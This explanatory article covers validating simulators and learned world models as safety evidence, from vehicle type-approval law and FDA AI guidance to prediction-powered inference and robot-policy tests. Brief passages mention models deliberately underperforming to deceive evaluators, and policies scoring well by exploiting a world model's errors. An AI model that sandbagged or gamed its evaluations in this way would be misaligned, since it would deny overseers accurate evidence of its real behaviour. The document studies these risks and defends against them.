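The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) already set a strict procedure for virtual testing in ordinary type approval. It requires a physical test and proof that the model's results are comparable to the test's. The approval authority receives a validation report. If the manufacturer later changes the model or the software in a way likely to invalidate the report, it must inform the authority, which may require a new validation.

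This procedure suits a well-defined calculation, such as the strength of a seat mounting. An automated driving system faces so many situations that a single physical comparison covers very little. Regulation 2022/1426, the European Union's law on the type approval of fully automated vehicles, therefore adds a fuller credibility assessment in an annex. Manufacturers describe the toolchain's assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty, check the code and the calculations, and choose measures for comparing simulated results with physical ones. They also analyse how an error in each tool could affect human safety, which V&V 40 calls decision consequence, and how strongly the tool's results influence the driving system, which V&V 40 calls model influence.

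SimForge, a vendor of simulation tools, points out that the annex also requires manufacturers to store every version of the toolchain that they used to release data, and to be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. Without such records, a manufacturer could validate one version and run the decisive tests on another. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's guidance on the regulation, includes an appendix on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

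The European and UN rules both leave the choice of simulator to the manufacturer and depend on documentation, comparison with physical tests and review by an authority. Neither sets a general percentage by which simulated and real results may differ. A single figure would make little sense, because the car in the earlier example needs a simulator accurate to about 4% at 50 km/h, while a much less accurate one is enough at 40 km/h.

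### The same logic for AI models

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied V&V 40's logic to AI in draft guidance on models whose output supports regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The guidance does not cover AI used to discover drugs. FDA guidance generally does not bind companies, even in final form.

The framework has seven steps. A company defines the question of interest and the context of use, then assesses the model risk based on the model's influence and the decision's consequence. It plans how to establish the credibility of the model's output, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

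In one of the FDA's examples, a clinical trial tests a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. An AI model identifies patients at low risk, who can go home after taking the drug while the others stay in hospital for observation. The model alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill a patient, so the model risk is high. In another example, a model checks how much of a drug a machine puts into each vial. An error could again harm patients, but the company also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which reduces the model's influence.

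If a model isn't credible enough, the company can add other evidence, make the assessment more rigorous, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the model or abandon the proposed use. In the hospital example, doctors could observe every patient for the first few hours and use the model only to decide who stays longer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers models such as those behind coding agents. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to what happens outside the test environment. The companies also agree to limit the risk that a model deceives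 its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly.

For a coding agent, the commitment to external validity covers the central question of whether 300,000 simulated sessions are informative about real customers. But the code has no equivalent of the physical comparison in European vehicle law. It does not specify how many real sessions a developer should compare with simulated ones, or how closely the two should agree. A numerical requirement might be premature, because evaluators have far less experience comparing simulated and real sessions than carmakers have comparing stopping distances. Until one exists, two companies could both claim external validity based on very different evidence.

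### Can anyone check the declaration?

Barbedienne and colleagues, whose group includes engineers from Renault and Stellantis, compared five approaches to assessing a simulation's credibility, including NASA's standard, the European regulation and a questionnaire from their own research institute. They found that the approaches remain largely declarative, meaning that a supplier reports how it validated its model, and whoever relies on the model has few ways to verify the report independently. The problem is worse when a carmaker buys a sensor model from one company and a tyre model from another, because suppliers may be unable to share their test data.

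They also argue that these approaches assess single models, whereas a driving simulator combines many. The combination can be unacceptable even when each model is acceptable by itself. In the wet-road example, suppose the sensor model detects the pedestrian 0.05 seconds too early, the brake model responds 0.05 seconds too early, and the tyre model overestimates friction by 3%. Any one of these errors makes the real stopping distance about 0.7 m longer than the simulated one, and the car still stops half a metre short of the pedestrian. With all three, the real distance is 2.1 m longer, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h.

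Engineers can use sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when they vary an input, to look for the models that matter most. The form that needs the fewest runs varies each parameter slightly around one starting point, which takes 41 runs for a simulator with 40 parameters. The result applies only near that point. For example, a 3% change in friction on a dry road does not affect whether the car stops within 30 m, but on a wet road it could. The Morris method repeats the procedure from many starting points, and with 20 of them the same simulator needs 820 runs. Both methods rank individual parameters, but Barbedienne and colleagues want to know the influence of a whole model, such as the tyre model with all its parameters and equations. They suggest replacing one model at a time with a simplified or degraded version and observing how much the final output changes,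 but they have not yet turned this into a working method.

The paper's criticism of assemblies is sound but overstated for the European regulation, whose credibility annex covers the integrated toolchain as well as the separate models. A physical test of the complete car also exposes the combined effect of all the errors, at least in the tested conditions. In the example, a single well-measured stop on the wet track would reveal the missing 2.1 m. The paper provides less support for its concern about declarations. It includes no case of a supplier overstating a model's credibility and does not examine how authorities check suppliers' reports in practice.

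One of regulators' three kinds of check is an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and, as Inside Global Tech notes, its analysis of the scenarios that the car may meet. An auditor can discover that a manufacturer never validated its simulator in rain, or that it changed the software after validation. But an audit of documents produces no new measurements, so if the supplier's tests missed a 3% error in a tyre model, an auditor is unlikely to find it.

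Physical spot checks provide new measurements, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has issued guidance on the tests that a type-approval authority conducts itself (JRC, 2025). However, a small number of tests can miss failures. Suppose the car would fail in reality in 5% of the cases it passes in simulation. Twenty track tests chosen at random from all the cases it passes in simulation would have a 36% chance of finding no failure. An assessor can improve the odds of finding one by choosing cases with a narrow margin or cases near the edge of the validation domain. Virtual confirmatory tests are cheaper, but if the assessor runs them in the manufacturer's own toolchain, they will reproduce its errors.

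Monitoring cars in service covers far more driving, but the public bears the risk in the meantime. Suppose 10,000 automated cars each drive 40 km a day, or 146 million km a year altogether. At the average American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, they would cause about one death a year. If they were twice as dangerous and deaths occurred independently, there would still be a 36% chance of no more than one death in the first year, so the regulator could not tell from deaths alone that the safety case was wrong.

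Less serious events happen often enough to provide evidence about a simulator's accuracy much sooner. If the simulator predicts an emergency stop every 5,000 km and the cars' data recorders show one every 2,000 km, the discrepancy will be obvious within days. Agreement on emergency stops would be much weaker evidence about how well the simulator predicts rare fatal crashes.

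## Correcting simulated results with real measurements

When simulated and real results disagree, a developer can still use the simulation by running a few real trials to measure the difference and correcting the simulated results by that amount. This works well for fairly common failures but helps much less with the very rare failures that dominate a safety case.

### Measuring the simulator's error

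Suppose the developer of the coding agent wants to know how often the agent overwrites a file that the customer wanted to keep. This is a milder and much more common failure than wiping a database. The developer simulates 10,000 sessions, and the agent overwrites a file in 4% of them. The developer then draws another 200 tasks from the same stream of customer requests and runs each one twice, once on the customer's real server and once in the simulator. These 200 paired trials come out as follows:

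| | Fails in simulator | Passes in simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Passes in reality | 2 | 184 | 186 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Let *S* be 1 if a simulated run fails and 0 if it passes, and let *R* be the same for the real run. However bad the simulator is, it is always true that

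mean of *R* = mean of *S* + mean of (*R* − *S*).

The developer estimates the first term on the right from the *N* simulated runs and the second from the *n* paired runs. In the example, the simulated rate is 4% and the average difference is (14 − 10)/200, or 2%, so the corrected failure rate is 6%.

The estimated failure rate from the real runs alone would be 7%. But the agent failed 5% of those 200 tasks in the simulator, compared with 4% of the larger set, so the 200 tasks were probably slightly harder than average. The method therefore lowers the estimate by one percentage point, to 6%.

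The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the developer repeated the whole exercise many times. The two sets of runs are independent, so their variances add:

variance = Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*R* − *S*)/*n*

For a result that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so Var(*S*) is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. The difference *R* − *S* is 1 in six of the paired trials, −1 in two and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 8/200 − 0.02² = 0.0396. Then

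variance = 0.0384/10,000 + 0.0396/200 ≈ 0.000202.

The square root of this is 1.42 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 2.8 points, on either side of 6%. With the 200 real runs alone, the interval would extend 3.5 points on either side of 7%. The developer would need about 320 real runs to reach 2.8 points without the simulator, so the simulated runs have replaced about 120 real ones.

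Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired trials. Simulating a million sessions instead of 10,000 would reduce the half-width only from 2.78 to 2.76 points.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, called the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to other statistics and tried it on scientific data, including an estimate of how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. Satellite-based predictions alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true value. With the correction, 21 parcels of land with trusted labels were enough to show that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the predictions.

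### How much a simulator can save

The correction can also make an estimate worse. The variance of the difference is

Var(*R* − *S*) = Var(*R*) + Var(*S*) − 2Cov(*R*, *S*),

where the covariance, Cov(*R*, *S*), measures how far real and simulated failures occur on the same tasks. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when simulated runs greatly outnumber real ones, the correction helps only if Var(*S*) is less than twice the covariance. For the coding agent, at least 6 of the simulator's 10 failures have to coincide with real ones. If none did, the simulated and real failure rates would be the same as before, but the half-width would be 4.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulator.

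*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the simulated results a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the real runs. In the example, the best weight is about 0.75, which gives a failure rate of 6.2% with a half-width of 2.7 points. In large samples, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as one from the real runs alone.

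*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on how many real trials any simulator can save in this way. With unlimited simulation, the number of real trials needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 therefore saves at most 81% of the real trials, 0.7 saves at most 49%, and 0.3 saves at most 9%.

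One of their experiments measured how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 paired drives plus 781 simulated ones gave as precise an average as 807 real drives. The correlation may have been so high partly because each simulation started from a recording of the real drive it was paired with. Another experiment measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. There the correlation was 0.07, and the simulator did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

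Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 paired robot trials to train a model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because the pairs used for training could not also be used in the estimate.

### What the correction assumes

The paired trials must come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. This may be hard for developers to achieve, because customers who volunteer for a trial may be unusual. Suppose sessions on large software projects make up a fifth of all sessions, and the simulator misses failures in 10% of them but is accurate for small projects. If the simulated failure rate is 4%, the real one is 6%. But if all the volunteers have small projects, the paired trials will show no simulator error on average, and the developer will report a rate of about 4%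 with a narrow interval around it.

Real data alone would be misleading here too. Reweighting cannot help if the sample contains no large projects. Luo and colleagues point out a related problem in driving, where test teams often deliberately collect interesting or dangerous situations.

The method also assumes that the real outcomes were recorded correctly. If customers noticed only 7 of the 14 overwritten files, the average difference would be (7 − 10)/200, and the corrected rate would drop to 2.5%. The correction would then move an underestimate further from the real rate. A developer who knows how often observers make such mistakes can adjust for them separately.

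Finally, engineers must not tune the simulator on the paired trials they use to correct it. If they adjust it until it reproduces the 200 real sessions, the differences will shrink for those sessions but not necessarily for others. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping", and in their tests on housing prices it produced intervals that were too narrow and contained the true value less often than they should have. Engineers can avoid this by tuning on some pairs and correcting with the rest. They also need new pairs when the agent changes, since a simulator that was 2 points too optimistic about one version may be 5 points too optimistic about the next.

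### A test with robot arms

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The robot attempted the task with the real object, and a physics simulator repeated the attempt with the 3D model. Each attempt earned a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

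The researchers tested two robot control programs, called policies. One had learned only to pick up a tomato, and the other was a general-purpose model called π0 that they had trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and several hundred or more extra simulations, up to 700 for the first policy and about 2,100 for the second. They repeated the calculation for 100 random selections of the paired trials.

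| Program and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The saving disappeared in the last test because the difference between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did. The robot's average real score there was 0.98, which left little variation for the simulator to predict. This is discouraging for safety cases, because a system that is ready for release should also succeed nearly every time. A simulator can still help with such a system, but only if it predicts which of the few difficult cases will go wrong.

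Chance also weakens the correlation. A robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from what looks like the same position. Badithela and colleagues therefore used the same random seed in simulation and in the real world, and averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real attempt. A coding agent is similarly unpredictable, so its developer could simulate each real task several times and use the share of failures as *S*.

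The experiment did not fully meet the assumption of a common distribution. The extra simulations used objects from an online library, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. In the test with four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The corrected estimate was therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. The lower score on the library objects could be due to chance, or those objects could be harder than the real ones, in which case the correction made the estimate worse.

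With only 60 trials, the usual 1.96 formula can also give an interval that is too narrow. Badithela and colleagues used wider intervals that are valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have a known range. They also tested the *Sim2Val* method, which estimates the variance from the paired trials, on artificial data with a known mean. In some tests, the share of its intervals that contained the mean fell below the stated confidence level as the number of simulated runs grew. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for testing finer robot movements, has since adopted the same kind of correction with intervals valid for small samples.

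*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a different method, in which a bad simulator can widen the interval but never invalidate it. For every possible value of the success rate, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value on each real trial. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The 95% interval consists of all the values against which the gambler has not reached $20. The simulator only suggests how much to bet, so a good one helps rule out wrong values sooner. Testers can also stop after any number of trials without invalidating the interval. The guarantee is proven, but the method has so far been demonstrated only on synthetic examples.

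### Cheap and expensive simulators

The same correction applies in multi-fidelity testing, where engineers combine a fast, crude simulator with a slow, detailed one that stands in for reality. They run many scenarios in the crude simulator, run a random sample in both, and add the average difference to the crude simulator's result.

Luo and colleagues did this with driving scenarios near long vehicles. They used a simulation in which the other vehicles followed fixed paths, and a second one, which needed more computing, in which those vehicles reacted to the car. By adding 1,669 runs of the first simulation, the team could have cut the runs of the second from 715 to 350 and still estimated the car's average deviation from its expected path with the same precision.

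The result is an estimate of what the detailed simulator would show. To reach a claim about the road, engineers have to add a further correction:

real rate = crude rate + (detailed − crude) + (real − detailed)

Each term adds its own variance, and the last term, the difference between the detailed simulator and reality, still requires real trials. Since the detailed simulator should be closer to reality than the crude one, this difference may vary less than the difference between the crude simulator and reality, so engineers may need fewer real trials.

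Crude simulators are often least reliable about failures. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared crude and detailed simulators on two driving systems. The simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of these shared verdicts were passes. The simulators agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. In a test where another car cuts in, searches that used only the crude simulator ran about 610 scenarios each and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches with the detailed simulator ran about 320 scenarios each and found 129 failures on average.

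The SimFusion program learns to predict when the crude and detailed simulators will agree. It runs a scenario in the crude simulator if it predicts agreement and in the detailed one otherwise. In the same amount of time, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. But when Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the crude simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a highway test.

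Those missed failures are tolerable in a search for faults but would seriously distort an estimated failure rate. Engineers who want a failure rate still need to run a random sample of scenarios in both simulators.

### Rare failures

Random sampling seldom produces a rare failure, even in a perfect simulator. Importance sampling deals with this by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality and giving each result a smaller weight to compensate. If a scenario *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real driving and *q*(*x*) in the test, its weight is *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and

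estimated rate = average of *S*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out close to an automated car on a wet road in 1 of every 100,000 trips. The simulated car hits the pedestrian in 10% of these encounters and never fails otherwise, so its failure rate is 1 in a million trips. The chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 ordinary simulated trips is 99%.

Now suppose the tester makes half of the 10,000 trips include this encounter. The car fails about 500 times, and each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated rate is 500 × 0.00002/10,000, which is again 1 in a million, with a 95% half-width of about 0.09 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500 million simulated trips to be as precise.

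However, importance sampling estimates the failure rate of the simulated car. If the simulator assumes too much grip, the real car might hit the pedestrian in 40% of these encounters, making its failure rate 4 in a million. More simulated runs would only narrow the interval around the simulated rate of 1 in a million. The weights account for how often the tester chose each scenario, but not for how a real car would behave in it.

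The estimate is also only as accurate as *p*(*x*), and Op den Camp and de Gelder's risk formula has the same weakness. Badithela and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work that used importance sampling to assess a self-driving system. They argue that the real mix of environments is hard to model in simulation, so the resulting guarantee may be biased.

The tester needs real trials to correct the simulator's error, but a small random sample is almost useless for a rate this low. Suppose the tester makes 200 paired trips and sees no failure in either setting. Every difference is zero, so the estimated variance of the difference is also zero. The prediction-powered formula then leaves the estimate at 1 in a million with a half-width of 0.09 in a million, even though 200 trips are too few to confirm it.

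That precision is false, because by the 3/*n* rule, 200 clean trips are compatible with a real failure rate of up to about 1.5%, 15,000 times the estimate. The betting method avoids the false precision, but it can't give an upper bound below about 1.5% either. Each clean trip multiplies the gambler's money against a candidate failure rate *r* by at most 1/(1 − *r*), whatever the simulator predicted, so after 200 clean trips the gambler cannot have reached $20 against any rate below about 1.5%.

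The tester can learn much more from 200 real trials by staging the dangerous encounter on a track with a dummy pedestrian. If the real car hits the dummy in 80 of 200 runs, its failure rate in the encounter is 40%, give or take about 7 points. Multiplying by the frequency of the encounter gives 4 failures in a million trips, give or take 0.7. The track tests show that the simulator's estimate of the failure rate was too low by a factor of four.

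This estimate covers only the encounter that the tester thought to stage. The simulated car never failed in any other situation, but the track tests don't show whether the real car would. For example, low sun might blind the real car's camera in a way that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Showing that all such failures together occur on at most one in a million trips would again take about 3 million trips on real roads without a failure.

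## Generated worlds as test environments

Low sun is hard to build into a physics simulator, because engineers have to model the glare, the lens and the road surface separately. A world model learns from recordings what such scenes look like. Robot and driving developers now test policies inside the video these models generate, and judge from it whether the policy succeeded. So far these tests have ranked policies well, but there is much less evidence that they give the right failure rate, which a safety case needs.

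### How the test runs

Suppose a robot has to put a banana in a bowl. The tester starts with a real photograph of the table and a written instruction. The policy uses both to choose the arm's next movements. The world model uses the photograph and those movements to generate the images that the robot's cameras would show next. The policy uses the generated images to choose again, and the loop continues until time runs out. A person or an AI grader then watches the attempt, which engineers call a rollout, and marks it as a success or a failure.

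*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind built at Google DeepMind. The team further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings so that it would accept a sequence of arm positions as input. Their robot has four cameras, so the model generates all four views together.

Engineers can inspect the assumptions in a physics simulator. If the simulated car stops too soon on a wet road, they can find that the friction coefficient is 0.8 and change it to 0.4. A world model has no explicit friction coefficient, because what it has learned about wet roads is spread across its weights and depends on which wet roads were in its training recordings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics simulator can have explicit assumptions about where it is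 valid, while a learned one relies on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. Verification is also difficult because nobody has specified how the generated road should behave.

Most world models also output only images. A physics simulator can report that the car passed 1.94 m from the pedestrian, but with generated video someone has to estimate the distance from the images. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that present a world model and found only six with a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters during a run.

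### The developers' case

Testing on hardware is slow. Evaluating OpenVLA, an open robot policy, took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts (cited in Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *GigaWorld-1*). Developers would like to repeat this kind of evaluation for every new version of a policy. A physics simulator needs no robot, but someone has to build a 3D model of each object, and cloth, liquids and people are hard to simulate. Choromanski and colleagues add that making the images realistic enough can take months.

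A world model can take comparatively little labor and computation to build. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), one person needed about six hours to collect the robot recordings for each task, and training took roughly 18 hours on one processor. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) argue in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that a single world model could in principle test every policy on every task, because they all share one physical world.

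The case for testing in generated worlds is strongest for dangers that nobody wants to stage. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to photographs of a robot's table, then ran the robot's policy in a world model starting from the edited images. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. They do not report how many predicted dangers failed to recur, but in a search for faults, such false alarms matter much less than dangers that the world model fails to show.

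Driving companies have similar reasons. Choromanski and colleagues cite GAIA-3, a world model from the British self-driving company Wayve, as a parallel demonstration that edited scenes can help evaluate safety. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also mentions OmniDreams, a driving world model used in the simulator AlpaSim. With such a tool, a company could take a recording of an uneventful drive and generate a version in which a cyclist swerves.

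### Agreement with real trials

Choromanski and colleagues used a world model to evaluate eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, and compared the results with real trials. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people scored the eight-second rollouts. Across all their experiments, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates were correlated with the real ones but lower.

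The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For their best policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. To measure ranking errors, they took each item in a ranking, found the largest real difference between it and any other item that the simulator wrongly placed above or below it, and averaged these differences. The average was 0.06, or six percentage points, and a perfect ranking would score zero. Both figures rest on very few comparisons. If there is one pair of success rates for each of the four changes, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

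Wang, Syed and colleagues tested four policy designs, each at several stages of training, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of pieces. Every policy started from the same 20 configurations in the generated world and on the real robot. Scores in the two settings correlated strongly on all four tasks. On every task except block-pushing, policies tended to score slightly higher in the generated world than in reality, the opposite of the error in the Veo test. A safety case therefore cannot assume that world models will underestimate a policy's real performance.

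The test was also favourable because the researchers drew the 20 configurations from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. And 20 trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate, since a policy that succeeds in 18 of them could have a true rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

*WorldGym* (Quevedo and colleagues, 2026 version) reports that policies' success rates in its world model correlate highly with their real success rates. PaperNotes, a site that summarises research papers, puts the correlation at 0.78. One part of the test covers 17 tasks with 10 starting images each. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran that part with three policies. Both papers took the real success rates from another team's published trials.

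The highest figure, a correlation of 0.986, comes from *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, a page published by Runway, which develops and sells video-generation models. The figure covers a subset of the policies Runway tested. Runway says the study evaluated the ranking of policies, not the accuracy of absolute success rates.

### Why a correct ranking is not a safety level

Suppose a company has four versions of a driving policy and will release only a version that hits the pedestrian in fewer than 1% of dangerous wet-road encounters. It tests all four in two world models, X and Y.

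| Version | Real collision rate | Rate in X | Rate in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0.8% | 24% |
| B | 4% | 0.4% | 12% |
| C | 2% | 0.2% | 6% |
| D | 0.5% | 0.05% | 1.5% |

Both world models rank the four versions correctly, and their predicted rates have a correlation of exactly 1 with the real rates. Yet relying on X would mean approving all four, including one that hits the pedestrian in 1 encounter out of 12, and relying on Y would mean rejecting all four, including the one that is safe enough. Correlation stays the same if every predicted rate is multiplied by ten or raised by five points, and the ranking measure depends only on the order of the predictions, so neither measure shows whether the predicted rates are too high or too low.

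Paired real trials can detect it, most easily for the worst policies. In 200 real encounters, version A would cause about 16 collisions and version D about one. The company could measure the factor of ten on A and assume it also holds for D.

An experiment by Quevedo and colleagues shows how badly such an assumption can fail. They ran OpenVLA in their world model and compared the results with those from LIBERO, a conventional simulator which they used in place of the real world. They then repeated the test with random noise added to the policy's movements.

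| Test | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| All tasks, slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| All tasks, moderate noise | 6% | 28% |
| All tasks, heavy noise | 0% | 12% |

In the first four rows, success rates in the world model and in LIBERO have a correlation of 0.98, and the world model's rates are 16 to 31 points too low. A correction based on a straight line fitted to these rows would fail for the slightly noisy policy. It would convert the policy's 50% success rate in the world model into a predicted 73% or so in LIBERO, where the actual rate was 9%.

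Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model preserved the rankings, but it did so only within each group of tests, not between groups. Over the four kinds of task, the unaltered policy has an average success rate of 42% in the world model, and the slightly noisy one has 50%. In LIBERO the corresponding figures are about 67% and 9%. The standard error on the 50% is 15 points, so the reversed order could be chance, but the world model still failed to reproduce the gap of more than 55 points seen in LIBERO.

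### How generated worlds go wrong

Quevedo and colleagues think that their world model tends to generate false successes when a policy's actions are unlike those in its training data. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, explain why this is likely. The training recordings contain only the actions that a human driver or an earlier policy took. Drivers rarely swerve onto the pavement at speed, so a world model has little data on what happens next and may generate something closer to ordinary driving. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. It is especially damaging for safety evidence because a policy that is about to fail is often doing something unusual.

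Errors also build up over time, because each generated image becomes an input to the next. Choromanski and colleagues kept rollouts to eight seconds and describe consistent rollouts of a minute or more as a goal for future work. Wang, Syed and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a little noise to the earlier images during training, so that their model learned to continue from imperfect ones. Its video stays stable for more than ten minutes. Stable video can still be inaccurate, however, for example if an object looks right but is in the wrong place. Their comparison of generated video with real recordings covered 19.2 seconds.

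Ma and colleagues studied long rollouts on a larger scale. They chained 324,000 short generated segments from entries to a public competition into full episodes of 20 to 30 segments. Human annotators scored whether each episode ended as the real one had and how realistic it looked. The researchers concluded that a world model's value as a test depends mainly on how faithfully it follows the policy's actions over a long episode, and much less on short-term visual realism.

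Some generated events are physically impossible. In one Veo rollout, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. In the world model of Quevedo and colleagues, an orange vanished. They suspect that the training data contain far fewer images of contact with objects than of an arm moving freely. In a driving test, if an obstacle vanishes just before the car reaches it, no collision occurs and the rollout counts as a success.

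A hazard may also be missing from the training data. A tester can edit black ice into the first image, but this changes only how the road looks. The world model generates the car's motion on the ice from what it has learned, and if its training recordings contain no skids, the car may drive across normally. Hazards that arise during a rollout are even harder to test. A child will run out from between parked cars only if the world model generates that event, and nothing ensures that it does so as often as it happens on real roads.

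Finally, a policy can score well by exploiting the world model's mistakes. Suppose the generated world shows a fast, careless grip on a glass as secure, although in reality that grip drops the glass three times in ten. A policy that always uses it will outscore a careful one, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will select it without intending to exploit the error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. Wu and colleagues warn that a controller may exploit a modelling artifact, and that agreement with reality depends on which policies were tested. A correlation measured on earlier policies is therefore weak evidence about a policy that developers have since tuned against the same world model.

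Shared training data make this worse. If a policy and its world model both learned from recordings with no icy roads, the policy may drive too fast on ice and the world model may show the car staying in control. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore make the value of such a test depend on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test.

### When a verdict should count as evidence

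In July 2026, Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich proposed five levels that a world model should pass before anyone accepts its results as assurance evidence. Each level requires all the lower ones, and a verdict counts only if the model has passed the highest level.

| Level | What the developer must show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and steady | Compare statistics of generated and real video |
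| L1 | Different actions have correspondingly different results | Command a manoeuvre and check whether the video shows it |
| L2 | Reactions are right within declared conditions and up to a declared length of rollout, and the system refuses anything outside them | Compare with measured physical behaviour, and run a detector for unfamiliar inputs |
| L3 | Testers can tell a failure of the world model from a failure of the policy | Identify the signs of each kind of failure, using records of real failures |
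| L4 | Within the declared conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | Measure the correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

The researchers applied the lower levels to two open driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), using 400 clips covering eight manoeuvres. For each clip, they gave the model a path to follow, and a separate program estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

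Vista's videos scored better on both measures of visual quality, but Epona followed commands better. Epona performed the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips and Vista in 33%, while random guessing would give 12.5%. Epona's car ended within 3 m of the commanded position in 28% of clips, and Vista's in 8%. A developer who chose between them by appearance would have picked the worse one for testing. The researchers acknowledge that two models are too few to show how often this happens. They also produced the two sets of videos in different ways. Both models pass L1, which requires only that they follow commands clearly more often than chance. Both were poor at starting and stopping, which is a serious weakness in a test of emergency braking.

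For L2, the team measured only how long the generated car stayed near its commanded path. They set the limit at an average error of 1.8 m, half the width of an American traffic lane. Vista stayed within this limit for 1.6 seconds and Epona for 3.2. The emergency stop from 50 km/h on a wet road in the earlier example takes about 3.8 seconds, so neither model could simulate the whole stop within the limit. The limit is also generous because the average includes the accurate first moments of each rollout. If the error grows steadily, the car is about 3.4 m from its commanded position by the end.

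The team did not compare either model with measured physical behaviour or test whether it could reject unfamiliar inputs, so neither model has reached L2. They also did not attempt L3 or L4. They write that no general method yet exists for declaring a world model's limits and reliably detecting inputs outside them, and that the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce. A detector that flagged the noisy policy's movements as unfamiliar would have prevented the 50% success rate that Quevedo and colleagues obtained.

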